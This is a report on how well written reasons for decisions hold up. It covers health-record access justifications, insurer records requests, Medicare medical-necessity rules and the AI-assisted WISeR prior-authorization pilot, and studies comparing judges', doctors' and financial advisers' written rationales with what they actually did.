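The Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires let staff open a patient's record without giving a reason if its rules allowed the access, for example because the doctor had a scheduled visit with the patient. Otherwise, staff picked a reason from a list or typed one. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015) analysed 20.5 million accesses over a year and found that the rules covered 85% of them. Of the typed reasons, 52% were nonsense or acronyms with no clear meaning. Staff typed far fewer reasons in the second half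 of the year, and the researchers suspect that many had switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. Staff at two Saudi hospitals also typed meaningless characters in 68% of their free-text reasons for overriding medication alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

The legible reasons in Buenos Aires did help the hospital improve its rules. Nutrition staff, referrals and billing accounted for 43% of the typed entries, and the hospital used the results to identify new kinds of legitimate access. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) found that staff at another hospital used exceptions so often, and gave so many standard or uninformative reasons, that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible. The informative reasons there still showed which needs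 the normal access rules did not cover.

Users probably entered much of the nonsense because they were in a hurry. An agent could easily fill in every box with a clear sentence, but reviewers would then lose the crude warning that random letters provide, and the sentence could still be false. Alassia and colleagues could not confirm even the legible reasons, because any user could choose any option.

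### Working out the reason from hospital data

Another approach is to look for the reason in existing data instead of asking staff. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, observed that hospital databases often already contain the reason for an access. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why Dave opened her record. An appointment with another doctor would explain it only if there were also a link between that doctor and Dave.

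An explanation here is a path through the database from the patient to the employee. The simplest path matches the patient in the access log to a patient in the appointments table, then matches the doctor in that appointment to the user in the log. A general version of such a path, called a template, is a database query. The hospital can run it on millions of accesses and turn each match into a sentence such as "Alice had an appointment with Dave on 1/1/2010". Software looks for templates that explain at least a set share of accesses (1% in the main test), and an administrator can then reject any that make no sense.

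An appointment usually names the doctor but not the nurses who work with them. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore inferred working groups from the log. If *n* people opened a patient's record, that record adds 1/*n*² to the strength of the link between any two of them. The record adds 1/4 if only two people opened it and 1/400 if twenty did. A clustering algorithm uses these links to sort staff into groups. A nurse's access counts as explained if someone in the nurse's group had an appointment with the patient.

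The researchers tested the method on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users. Simple templates explained 90% of accesses by finding an appointment or visit with the user, a document the user had written, or an earlier access by the same user. Adding the inferred groups raised the share above 94% on the day the researchers set aside for testing.

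Most of those successes were repeat accesses, which the method explains by the same person having opened the record before. That is a poor explanation if the first access was improper. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses. Longer templates, which also used the groups and the orders for tests and drugs, explained 73% of first accesses on the test day but produced more false matches. Fabbri and LeFevre measured false matches by adding an equal number of fake accesses, which paired staff and patients at random. With one version of the groups, about 7% of the accesses that the templates explained were fake, and this rose to about a third when the researchers added the orders. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2012) added patients' diagnoses, which doubled the share of first accesses explained.

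If the test day was typical, the remaining 6% would still be about 270,000 accesses a week. The largest numbers of unexplained accesses came from anaesthesiology, health information management, paging and information services, and the nurses who help with intravenous lines across the hospital. The data did not record why these nurses had treated a patient, so their unexplained accesses are more likely to reflect gaps in the data than snooping.

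Random pairs are also easier to catch than real snoops, who may look up a colleague's patient and so have an innocent explanation under the group template. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, in a different week of 8 million accesses, five simple reasons explained only 16–43% of the accesses that auditing rules had flagged as high-risk. Auditors can therefore learn little from the 94% figure about the accesses that concern them most.

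A reason drawn from an appointment is still harder to fake than one the user typed, because the user would have to tamper with another record. It shows that a legitimate reason existed, but not that it was the actual reason. It also can't show whether the user needed everything they opened, because a template links a user to a patient regardless of how much of the record the user read.

### An insurer asks for all records

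Suppose an insurer settling a claim for a knee operation asks the hospital for "all records", and an agent in the records office has to choose what to send. The agent first verifies that the request comes from the insurer. The treatment exemption does not apply because the purpose is payment, and the patient has not authorised the release of the full record.

The hospital's protocol for surgical claims allows the agent to send the surgeon's notes, the scans and the bill. The insurer wants the patient's whole medical history, so the request needs individual review. The hospital may rely on the insurer's judgment only if doing so is reasonable, which is doubtful here because the insurer hasn't explained why one knee claim requires so much. The hospital also has no policy that justifies sending complete records for such claims, so HHS would presume a violation if the agent sent them.

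The agent therefore sends what the protocol allows and asks what else the insurer needs to know. Starting with less is safer, because the insurer can always ask for more. The insurer asks why the operation took place five months after the surgeon recommended it. According to the surgeon's notes, the patient was receiving treatment for depression, and the surgeon waited for the psychiatrist to agree. The agent sends the psychiatrist's one-page letter approving the operation and withholds the rest of the psychiatric history. Competent reviewers could disagree about sending the letter, since the surgeon's notes might have been enough.

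HIPAA does not require the agent to write a reason for any of this. Disclosures for payment are exempt from the accounting of disclosures, and the rule on individual review requires no note. If the hospital wants a note, "minimum necessary information disclosed for claim review" would be useless, because it would fit any claim. In a better note, the agent would list each document it sent with the question that document answers, identify what it withheld, and state that the letter explains the delay and the other psychiatric notes add nothing relevant. A reviewer could check the list against the log of what the agent sent, and the explanation against the surgeon's notes.

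Some of the note would be harder to check. Suppose the agent writes that it withheld an HIV test result because the result was irrelevant to the knee claim. The agent may have considered the result, or the export software may have omitted it by default and the agent added the reason afterwards. Either way, withholding the result is right for this claim. But an agent that relied on the software's default would also withhold it from a claim for HIV medication, where the insurer might need it.

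## Recording why a treatment was appropriate or was refused

US hospitals can seldom get paid for treating a patient unless the doctor's notes show why the patient needed the test, drug or hospital bed, though they can often release the patient's records without writing down why. If the payer refuses, US law increasingly requires it to give its own reason. The two sides usually have opposite financial interests, so each has a motive to find the weak points in what the other wrote, whereas a brokerage that reviews its own annuity sales has no such opponent.

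### Medical necessity

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. With exceptions such as certain preventive care, it may pay only for services that are "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury". Private insurers write their own definitions of medical necessity into their contracts. A treatment can be clinically appropriate without meeting these definitions, as when a doctor reasonably thinks an injection is worth trying but the insurer considers the evidence for it too weak.

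The statutory phrase alone is enough to decide few cases, so the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, and its regional contractors publish coverage policies for particular treatments. One such treatment is the epidural steroid injection, which treats back pain by delivering a drug close to the spinal nerves. The contractors' policies for these injections generally require several weeks of pain, a failed attempt at simpler treatment, and a score on a pain or disability scale. A repeat injection generally requires evidence that the last one brought substantial relief for about three months. These policies turn part of the standard into a checklist, but someone still has to judge whether the scan explains the pain.

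The payer usually sees only the chart, so it can refuse a patient who meets every condition if the chart leaves one out. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old rancher who for several years had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City each quarter for an epidural. In 2026 Medicare began requiring advance approval, and the clinic asked Curry to make an extra trip to fill in a form about how he felt, but he didn't go. The form may have asked for the pain score that the coverage policy requires, but the clinic could probably have gotten it by phone.

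### The expected length of a hospital stay

Medicare often pays a hospital more for an inpatient than for an outpatient kept under observation. Since 2013, the regulations have generally treated an inpatient admission as appropriate if the admitting doctor expects the patient to need hospital care that crosses two midnights. The doctor must base that expectation on factors such as the patient's history, other illnesses, the severity of the symptoms and the risk of something going wrong. Reviewers consider these factors only if they appear in the medical record.

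Suppose an 82-year-old with heart failure arrives on Monday evening with pneumonia and low oxygen. The doctor expects her to need intravenous antibiotics until Wednesday, but she improves and goes home on Tuesday. Medicare can still pay for the admission, because reviewers judge the expectation by what the doctor knew on Monday. If the doctor had expected a shorter stay from the start, Medicare could still pay, but only if the record supported an exception.

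The doctor's signed order carries no presumptive weight, so reviewers assess it against the rest of the record. The oxygen readings are good evidence of whether the expectation was reasonable, because a nurse took them before anyone knew how the case would turn out, and the record system time-stamped them. Reviewers should still read the surrounding narrative with some caution, since clinicians often copy old notes forward and make mistakes.

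### Physical restraint

Hospitals that participate in Medicare must record more about a restraint than about most treatments. Federal rules allow staff to restrain a patient only when less restrictive measures would not keep the patient or others safe, and require them to stop as early as possible. Nobody may write a standing order for restraint. When staff restrain an adult for violent behaviour, each order lasts at most four hours, and a doctor or another qualified clinician must examine the patient in person within an hour.

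The record must describe the patient's behaviour, any less restrictive alternatives staff tried, the restraint they used, the symptoms that justified it, how the patient responded, and why staff continued the restraint. "Agitated, restrained for safety" would be inadequate. A better note might state that the patient hit a nurse at 2.10 a.m., that neither a quieter room nor his daughter's presence calmed him, and that staff removed the straps at 3.00 when he fell asleep.

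A reviewer could check that note against the incident report and with the daughter. It would be harder to check whether staff seriously tried the quieter room, because the people who tried it also applied the restraint, and the patient may remember little of it. Still, the list of required contents makes omissions visible, much as FINRA's list does for annuity exchanges, and the time limits force staff to reconsider while they can still change the patient's care.

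### What a payer must write when it refuses

Under prior authorization, a payer covers a service only if it has approved the service beforehand. This is common in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that people can choose instead of traditional Medicare. In traditional Medicare, prior authorization applied to less than 1% of spending on outpatient and doctors' services in 2023, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

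Medicare Advantage plans have refused care they should have covered. Undark (2026) cites a 2022 memorandum by the HHS inspector general, which found that more than one in ten denials were for services that apparently met the coverage rules. Plans also overturned 81% of the denials appealed in 2024. That figure can't be applied to all denials, because patients and doctors tend to appeal the cases they expect to win and may add documents missing from the original request.

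Since January 2026, the federal rule CMS-0057-F has required many payers to give a specific reason for each denial. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* says the rule covers Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program, and insurers on the federal marketplace. Payers must generally decide urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven calendar days. The rule does not apply to prescription drugs.

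A doctor given a reason such as "the chart does not show four weeks of physiotherapy" knows what to send, or what to contest if the physiotherapy notes were in the file. But a reason can be specific and true without being faithful to how the decision was made. Suppose an insurer's software selects expensive requests for close inspection and approves cheap ones with the same gap. The letter about physiotherapy would be right about the chart but would omit why the insurer refused this patient and not others.

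Payers must also publish their overall figures, which can reveal a pattern like that. Hughes (2026), in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*, reports that KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed the first year's data. Insurers denied at least one in eight standard requests, and rates at major insurers ranged from 2% to 25%. A regulator can use these figures to identify an unusual insurer, but would have to read individual files to find out whether its reasons were good.

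Several states also require a human to make any decision to deny care. Since 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and software used in the review must consider the patient's own circumstances. Texas prohibits reviewers from using an automated system to make all or part of an adverse decision. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and exercise independent judgment. A 2024 federal rule bars Medicare Advantage plans from basing a denial solely on AI, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*.

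These laws determine who makes the decision, but a clinician can comply by signing a reason that software drafted. Insurers may eventually automate requests and appeals as well as decisions. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* describes UnitedHealth patent filings for software that would do all three, though the filings don't show that anyone uses the software.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

CMS brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare in January 2026 with the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run through 2031. It began with 13 services, including epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS-0057-F and the state insurance laws apply to other payers, so the pilot's safeguards come mainly from CMS's own terms.

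A doctor can request approval before treating the patient, or treat the patient and face a review before Medicare pays. According to AAMC, the association of US medical schools, the request goes to one of six private vendors, either directly or through Medicare's regional contractor. *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, by Virtix Health, the vendor in Washington, describes how the company checks that the request is eligible and then compares the clinical notes with Medicare's coverage criteria. The vendor then provisionally affirms the request or declines to affirm it, and a licensed clinician must decide every refusal.

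The AI's contribution is less clear. Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, acknowledged in slides for the state's hospitals that it used multiple AI tools and could better explain what it did and did not use them for.

CMS has a reasonable case for reviewing these services. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, KFF found that traditional Medicare spent $10.3 billion on skin substitutes in 2024, and average spending per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) gives an estimate of $5.8 billion for Medicare's 2022 spending on low-value services. Checking a claim before paying it also spares Medicare from trying to recover the money later.

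WISeR leaves the coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies. CMS also plans to exempt providers with a 90% approval rate on at least ten requests, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026).

Critics object most to how CMS pays the vendors. Each vendor receives a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, whereas CMS pays Medicare's regional contractors for the cost of their reviews. CMS's actuary warned that the vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to Deny Medicare Patients Care*. A vendor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but that deters bad refusals only when somebody appeals. Poor quality scores reduce a vendor's pay by only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation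 (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS.

By 30 March, Virtix had reviewed 6,096 requests and denied 3,233, or 53%, according to TecnoAndroid's *Medicare, l'IA decide le cure degli anziani*. The rates KFF found are far lower, but they aren't a fair comparison because CMS chose these services on suspicion of overuse. A high denial rate could result from unnecessary treatment, poor notes or poor reviewing, and one would need to read the reasons for the denials to tell which.

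### The reasons vendors gave

The government records show that some providers didn't receive any. CMS wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March 2026, and EFF published the letters on 27 October among more than 800 pages of records. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces the records, and *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson) describes the letters. On 6 February, Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Later that month, CMS told Zyter in Arizona it had learned that the company had sent no decision letters on prior authorization. In March, CMS told Virtix that providers had complained, and cited blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether Virtix was following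 the programme's guidance.

A doctor who receives a blank letter can only contest the decision by guessing what was wrong with the request. Still, these failures are weak evidence of whether the vendors' decisions were sound. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. That may be true, since a clinician can reach the right decision before the mailing system fails, but a patient who received no letter couldn't have known that.

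There is less evidence about completed letters. Doctors in Washington have complained of "blanket denials", Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, one patient there, 78-year-old Michael Edgerly, waited three weeks to be refused a spinal injection and another four for approval. A reversal like this can mean that the first refusal was wrong, or that the clinic sent better paperwork the second time. Neither Hanson nor EFF's September account reports an audit that compared vendors' stated reasons with patients' charts, but EFF's inventory of the records lists a CMS guide to vendor audits and quality measures, so the agency may have made such comparisons.

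Approvals can also lack grounds. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request automatically until it was ready. A doctor who received one of those approvals could easily have assumed that someone had checked the treatment against Medicare's criteria, although nobody had.

The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) quotes a statement in which CMS answers concerns about the AI by saying that the clinicians apply "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures". EFF doubts that this is enough, arguing that clinician review depends on whether reviewers have time to study a request and authority to override the software, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Critics also worry that busy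 clinicians will defer to the software's recommendation.

It would help to know how often clinicians reject the software's recommendations. If they almost never did, either the software would be very accurate or the clinicians would be adding little. Testing them on cases with deliberately wrong recommendations could show which. When Think Global Health asked about denials, a simpler matter, the head of Humata, the Oklahoma vendor, and a spokesperson for Cohere in Texas both referred the questions to CMS.

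CMS has enforced its deadlines more visibly. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reports that CMS made Virtix submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions. Virtix says that it cut its average time for prior authorizations to 1.18 days and that the plan closed in August. A regulator can measure delay from timestamps, but a clinician has to read the chart to find out whether a reason is correct.

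### Fewer procedures, for unknown reasons

WISeR has reduced the use of the services it covers. In October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, using a dataset of more than 310 million patient records. HealthDay (2026) reports that they counted patient visits involving the covered services in each state each month, and compared January to June 2026 with the previous two years. They then subtracted the change in all the other states and the District of Columbia from the change in the six WISeR states. This difference-in-differences method removes trends that affect the whole country.

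Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% from their earlier level, and the other covered services fell by 19.5%. The researchers found no significant change in services that did not need approval, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the declines. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures funded the study, and one of the two authors disclosed ties to the organization.

Neprash acknowledged that the data can't show whether patients needed the treatment they didn't get. A visit count doesn't include the scan, the pain score or what the patient had already tried. The fall could have come from vendors refusing useless injections or useful ones, or from doctors who stopped asking because the paperwork took too long.

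Delay could also explain some of the fall. A survey of Washington hospitals, reported by Senator Cantwell's office, found that procedures which used to take two weeks to complete were taking four to eight. If every patient had still been treated, but two to six weeks later, the first 26 weeks would have contained two to six weeks' fewer procedures, a fall of roughly 8–23%. Both measured falls lie within that range, though the arithmetic is rough and delays may be longer in Washington than in the other states. Delay alone would produce a dip followed by a recovery, so later monthly figures should show how much of the fall it explains.

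Finding out whether the refusals were right would require independent clinicians to judge a sample of refused requests against Medicare's criteria, using the patients' charts but without seeing the vendor's reasons, and then compare their judgments with those reasons. They would also have to follow the patients, since some would get the treatment later and others would get worse without it. The answer will matter more if WISeR grows. CMS's June 2025 planning document lists cancer treatment and air ambulances among the services it might add, and winning an appeal weeks later would do little for a patient who needed an air ambulance.

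## How accurate and useful human-written rationales have been

Regulators who require written reasons expect that having to write will make people decide more carefully, and that reviewers will learn from the record what happened. Experiments on judges and a study of government contracts give some evidence that a duty to write changes decisions. But studies of medical notes and advice files show that professionals often record things they didn't do or leave out what a reviewer would need. An agent's rationale has to be compared with these flawed human records.

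### Whether writing improves the decision

*Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) reports the most direct test, a set of experiments on serving Chinese judges. An earlier version, in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016), gives detailed figures. In that version, 145 judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, fatally injuring one of them. They had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter. Half the judges also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day. The bribe was a matter for a separate trial and had no bearing on self-defence.

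Some judges decided straight away, some had to write their reasons first, and some had to wait one minute before deciding. The average sentences, in years, were as follows.

| Procedure | No bribe mentioned | Bribe mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait one minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Writing first cut the effect of the bribe by almost a year, but with only about 24 judges in each group, this reduction was just marginally significant (p < 0.1). Waiting one minute worked about as well, though its effect fell slightly short of marginal significance. The benefit may therefore come mainly from stopping to think, which a firm could arrange without keeping any document.

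Liu also checked whether writing made judges ignore everything unusual about a defendant. In a theft case, some judges learned that the thief had a recent conviction, which Chinese law requires them to count. The conviction added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote first.

In another of Liu's experiments, every judge gave written reasons, and the only difference was whether they wrote them before or after deciding. In the case they judged, a poor motorcyclist taking his pregnant wife to hospital had injured a man, and the law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Full compensation was ordered by 65% of the judges who wrote their reasons first, compared with 32% of those who decided first. Following the letter of the law is not the same as meeting a judgment-based standard, and the lenient judges were arguably wiser. Still, the result supports the SEC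 staff's objection to comparing investments after choosing one.

In the published article, Liu also found that judges' biases became stronger when they delegated the writing of their reasons, as many judges do with law clerks. A broker who decided on an annuity exchange and then had an AI agent write the rationale would be in a similar position.

*Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz, 2025) studied a US programme that awards government contracts to small businesses with disadvantaged owners. Officials could award these contracts without competition or explanation. From March 2011, they had to publish a justification for uncompeted contracts worth more than $20 million. Stiglitz compared large and small contracts before and after the change, and a 2021 draft of the study estimated that uncompeted awards fell by about 35 percentage points. Comparing contracts just above and just below $20 million gave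 a larger estimate of about 50 points, but this is less reliable because the published version found that sophisticated organisations had sorted themselves around the threshold.

This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that officials reasoned better. Some may have held a competition because they had no justification they wanted to publish, and others because it was easier than the paperwork. The government also made fewer large awards under the programme after the change, which is a drawback if some of the contracts it didn't award would have been worthwhile.

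Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on how people decide when they expect to justify themselves. They concluded that accountability can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It reduces bias most effectively when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when they expect a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. People who have already committed to a choice tend to defend it. A broker recommending the exchange in the running example knows that the firm earns more from the new contract, and so may have a fair idea of what the firm would like to read.

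What people must account for also matters. Under process accountability, a reviewer judges how someone decided, and under outcome accountability, how the decision turned out. A documented rationale is a form of process accountability. Experiments have tended to favour this form, though Patil, Vieider and Tetlock point out blind spots in that research in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. Three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgments when each fact contributed separately to the answer. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, in which the meaning of one fact depended on the others, a limit especially relevant to judgment-based standards.

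Judging suitability is usually a complex task, because how much a surrender charge matters depends on when the customer will need the money. Writing down each factor in turn could therefore help a broker remember them all without helping much with the judgment.

### Whether medical notes match what happened

Checking whether a record is accurate requires watching the event and then reading the record. Researchers seldom do this, partly because doctors dislike it. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers follow nine emergency doctors in training through 180 patient visits at two US hospitals (*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, 2019). The doctors believed the study was about how they worked and spent their time. The observers recorded the conversations and ticked off each step of the physical examination, and the researchers compared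 both with the doctors' notes.

Emergency notes usually include a "review of systems", a list of the parts of the body whose symptoms the doctor asked about. The typical note listed 14 body systems, while the recording supported five. Overall, the researchers could confirm 38.5% of the systems listed. Many doctors used a stock statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Without that statement, the figure is 54.2%. For physical examinations, observers confirmed 53.2% of the entries that described something they could have seen.

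Error rates varied by body region. When patients came in with abdominal or urinary complaints, 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose or throat. So the notes were fairly reliable about the part of the examination most likely to affect treatment, but they would have misled an auditor who took a recorded ear examination as a sign of a thorough doctor.

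Berdahl and colleagues point to two likely causes. Medicare and other payers had tied payment to the amount of documentation since the 1990s, and record software can fill in normal findings automatically. The numbers call for some caution because all nine doctors came from one training programme, and three others withdrew their data, citing privacy, after learning the study's real purpose. Most observers were students, who could have missed a subtle step or a second visit to the bedside. But the researchers counted generously, giving doctors credit for as many body systems as a question or movement could plausibly cover.

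Copying is a more common problem than invention, and easier to measure. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes on almost two million patients at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. It counted words as duplicate if they were part of a ten-word sequence that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicate, and the share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for those written in 2020. Slightly more of the duplicate text came from the writer's own earlier notes than from other people's.

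The method misses paraphrases, so it probably understates the repetition, though some of the matching text will have come from shared templates. Steinkamp and colleagues consider copying a rational response to record systems that require a new document for every encounter. If a patient's heart condition still matters and a doctor doesn't repeat it, the next reader has to search for it. But copying spreads errors until nobody can correct every instance. And if Thursday's note repeats Wednesday's description of a wound, a reviewer can't tell whether the nurse looked again and saw no change or didn't look.

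### What reviewers found in financial advice files

Nobody has run a similar large-scale observation study in finance, so most of the evidence comes from regulators who read files after the advice was given. Some of the most detailed published results come from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which checks whether the file shows that the adviser met the legal duty to act in the client's best interests.

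ASIC's *Financial advice* (2018) covers advisers at Australia's five largest banking and financial services groups. The reviewers chose cases where an adviser had recommended the group's own retirement-savings platform to a new customer. In 75% of the files, the adviser had not demonstrated compliance. In 10% of all files, the reviewers were significantly concerned about the customer's finances, for example because the switch raised fees or worsened insurance cover without any benefit that fitted the customer's circumstances. In the other 65%, the file did not show that the customer was better off, but the reviewers could not say that the customer was worse off. Many advisers did not show that they had properly researched the customer's existing products.

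A poor file is therefore weak evidence of poor advice. The trade publication ifa reports a similar split in another ASIC review of retirement-savings advice, where 36% of files had faults in procedure, disclosure or record keeping but no sign that the member was at risk, and 15% did show signs of a risk of harm. It is harder to measure from files alone how often bad advice is well documented, because a complete and sensible file gives a reviewer little reason to doubt it.

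The sales figures in ASIC's 2018 report were arguably more revealing than the individual files. The groups' own products made up 21% of the lists advisers could recommend from, but received 68% of the money that customers invested on advice. ASIC did not expect the two figures to match, and an in-house product may be the right choice. Still, the pattern suggests that advisers were often influenced by the fact that their employer made the product, and few are likely to have written that down as a reason.

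Advice files on self-managed superannuation funds (SMSFs), which are retirement funds that savers run themselves, have fared no better. ASIC (2018) found that 91% of 250 randomly selected files did not comply, with faults ranging from poor record keeping to advice likely to cause serious losses. ASIC (2025) reviewed another 100 files, of which 62 failed to demonstrate compliance and 27 raised significant concerns about harm to the client. The reviewers used risk indicators to pick these 100 files (ASIC, *Review of SMSF establishment advice*, 2025), so the results can't show whether advice had improved.

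Checking the advice before the client received it did not help much. In the 2025 review, 47 files had a record of such a check, and 33 of them still appeared to breach the duty. That is a slightly higher share than in the whole sample, perhaps because firms checked the riskier cases. But ASIC (2026) found better compliance at firms whose written policies covered the specific factors that make these funds suitable or unsuitable.

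Some firms corrected their records of the advice rather than the advice itself. In a 2017 review of how large institutions supervised their advisers, ASIC found that auditors sometimes recommended amending customer files to make them compliant, according to Allens (2017). The audits were effective in only 18% of the files sampled. Drawing lessons from the review, Money Management told advisers to write notes at the time of the events and to keep a copy of the file as the auditor saw it. Without that copy, a later reader can't tell whether a note was written at the time or changed after the audit.

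Regulators have punished firms whose reasons for their advice were copied or inaccurate. In April 2025, ASIC secured an A$11 million penalty against Equiti Financial Services for "cookie cutter" advice that led clients to set up their own funds to buy property. In the United States, FINRA fined MetLife Securities $20 million in 2016 over annuity replacements like the one in the running example, and ordered it to pay customers another $5 million. The firm's paperwork had misstated or omitted costs and guarantees of the contracts customers already held, which made the new ones look better. FINRA treated these errors as negligence rather than deliberate deception.

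### Whether people know their own reasons

An honest and careful writer may still give the wrong reason. The classic argument for this is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, researchers asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices from a plausible theory of why someone would choose that way, rather than from observing their own thinking.

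Newell and Shanks dispute this reading in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). A shopper might compare the pairs from left to right and switch to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the best so far. With identical stockings, this rule favours the last pair. The shopper would be judging quality throughout and could truthfully deny having considered position.

That is a fair defence of the shoppers' self-knowledge, but it is less reassuring to a reviewer. Moving a pair from one end of the table to the other would still have changed how often people chose it. A reviewer could learn this from a counterfactual test but not from the shoppers' explanations, even if they described their thinking accurately.

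Professionals might do better, since they have training and more time. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

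That one experiment should not carry much weight. In a later preregistered experiment, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy. They also found at best weak evidence that the law itself made a difference. The two experiments used different cases, so the later result does not refute the earlier one, but we can be less sure how often sympathy sways judges.

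*Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) shows that judges' written reasons can omit a respectable influence on their decisions. Forty-eight Chinese judges decided an appeal after each was randomly given one of three precedents. Of those whose precedent strongly favoured the defendant, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% in the other two groups. Most judges read the precedent before the statute, but only 29% mentioned it in their reasons. The judges may have known that the precedent influenced them, but they had good reason to leave it out, because China's highest court forbids them to cite ordinary precedents as the basis for a judgment.

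Judges sometimes leave an influence out of an opinion to hide it. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found in experiments that judges influenced by something they should have ignored may use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. A reader who has only the opinion can't tell whether the judge was unaware of the influence, followed a convention about what to cite, or concealed it.

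### False, boilerplate and mistaken records

These studies show three kinds of failure, which need different checks. A false record describes something that didn't happen, such as an ear examination the doctor never carried out. A boilerplate record would fit almost any case, whether or not it is true. A sincere record can still be wrong about the reason for a decision, as when shoppers say they chose a pair of stockings for the fabric, but their choice depended on where the stockings lay.

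Suppose a human broker recommends the annuity exchange to the 71-year-old and writes that the customer asked for a guaranteed income. If the customer never asked, a phone call to the customer or a recording of the meeting could expose the false note. If the broker pastes the same sentence into every file, a supervisor can find the repetition by comparing files, though some of those customers may really have asked. But if the customer did ask, and the broker sincerely but wrongly believes that the request determined the recommendation, the customer would confirm the note. Only a counterfactual test of whether the broker would have made the same recommendation without the firm's "preferred" mark could expose the mistake.

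That test is hard to run on people, because nobody can make a broker forget a customer and decide again without the mark. The experiments on judges therefore compare groups, and can't show what influenced any particular judge. Regulators can look for patterns across many decisions, as ASIC did with in-house products, but a broker who advises thirty people a year may make too few decisions to show a pattern.

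The failures also overlap. A copied examination note is false if the doctor skipped the examination. A doctor who varied the wording each day would evade Steinkamp and colleagues' ten-word window without examining the patient any more often.

### Why such records were useful anyway

Professions have relied on these records for decades despite their faults, partly because somebody signs them. A signature establishes who made the decision and who will answer for it, which is otherwise hard to do when several people handle a case, though it doesn't make the contents true. Signers also have a reason to avoid false statements that somebody could check, because they could lose their careers over one. ASIC has banned advisers for serious failures, and in 2025 it disqualified, restricted or deregistered 48 auditors of self-managed funds.

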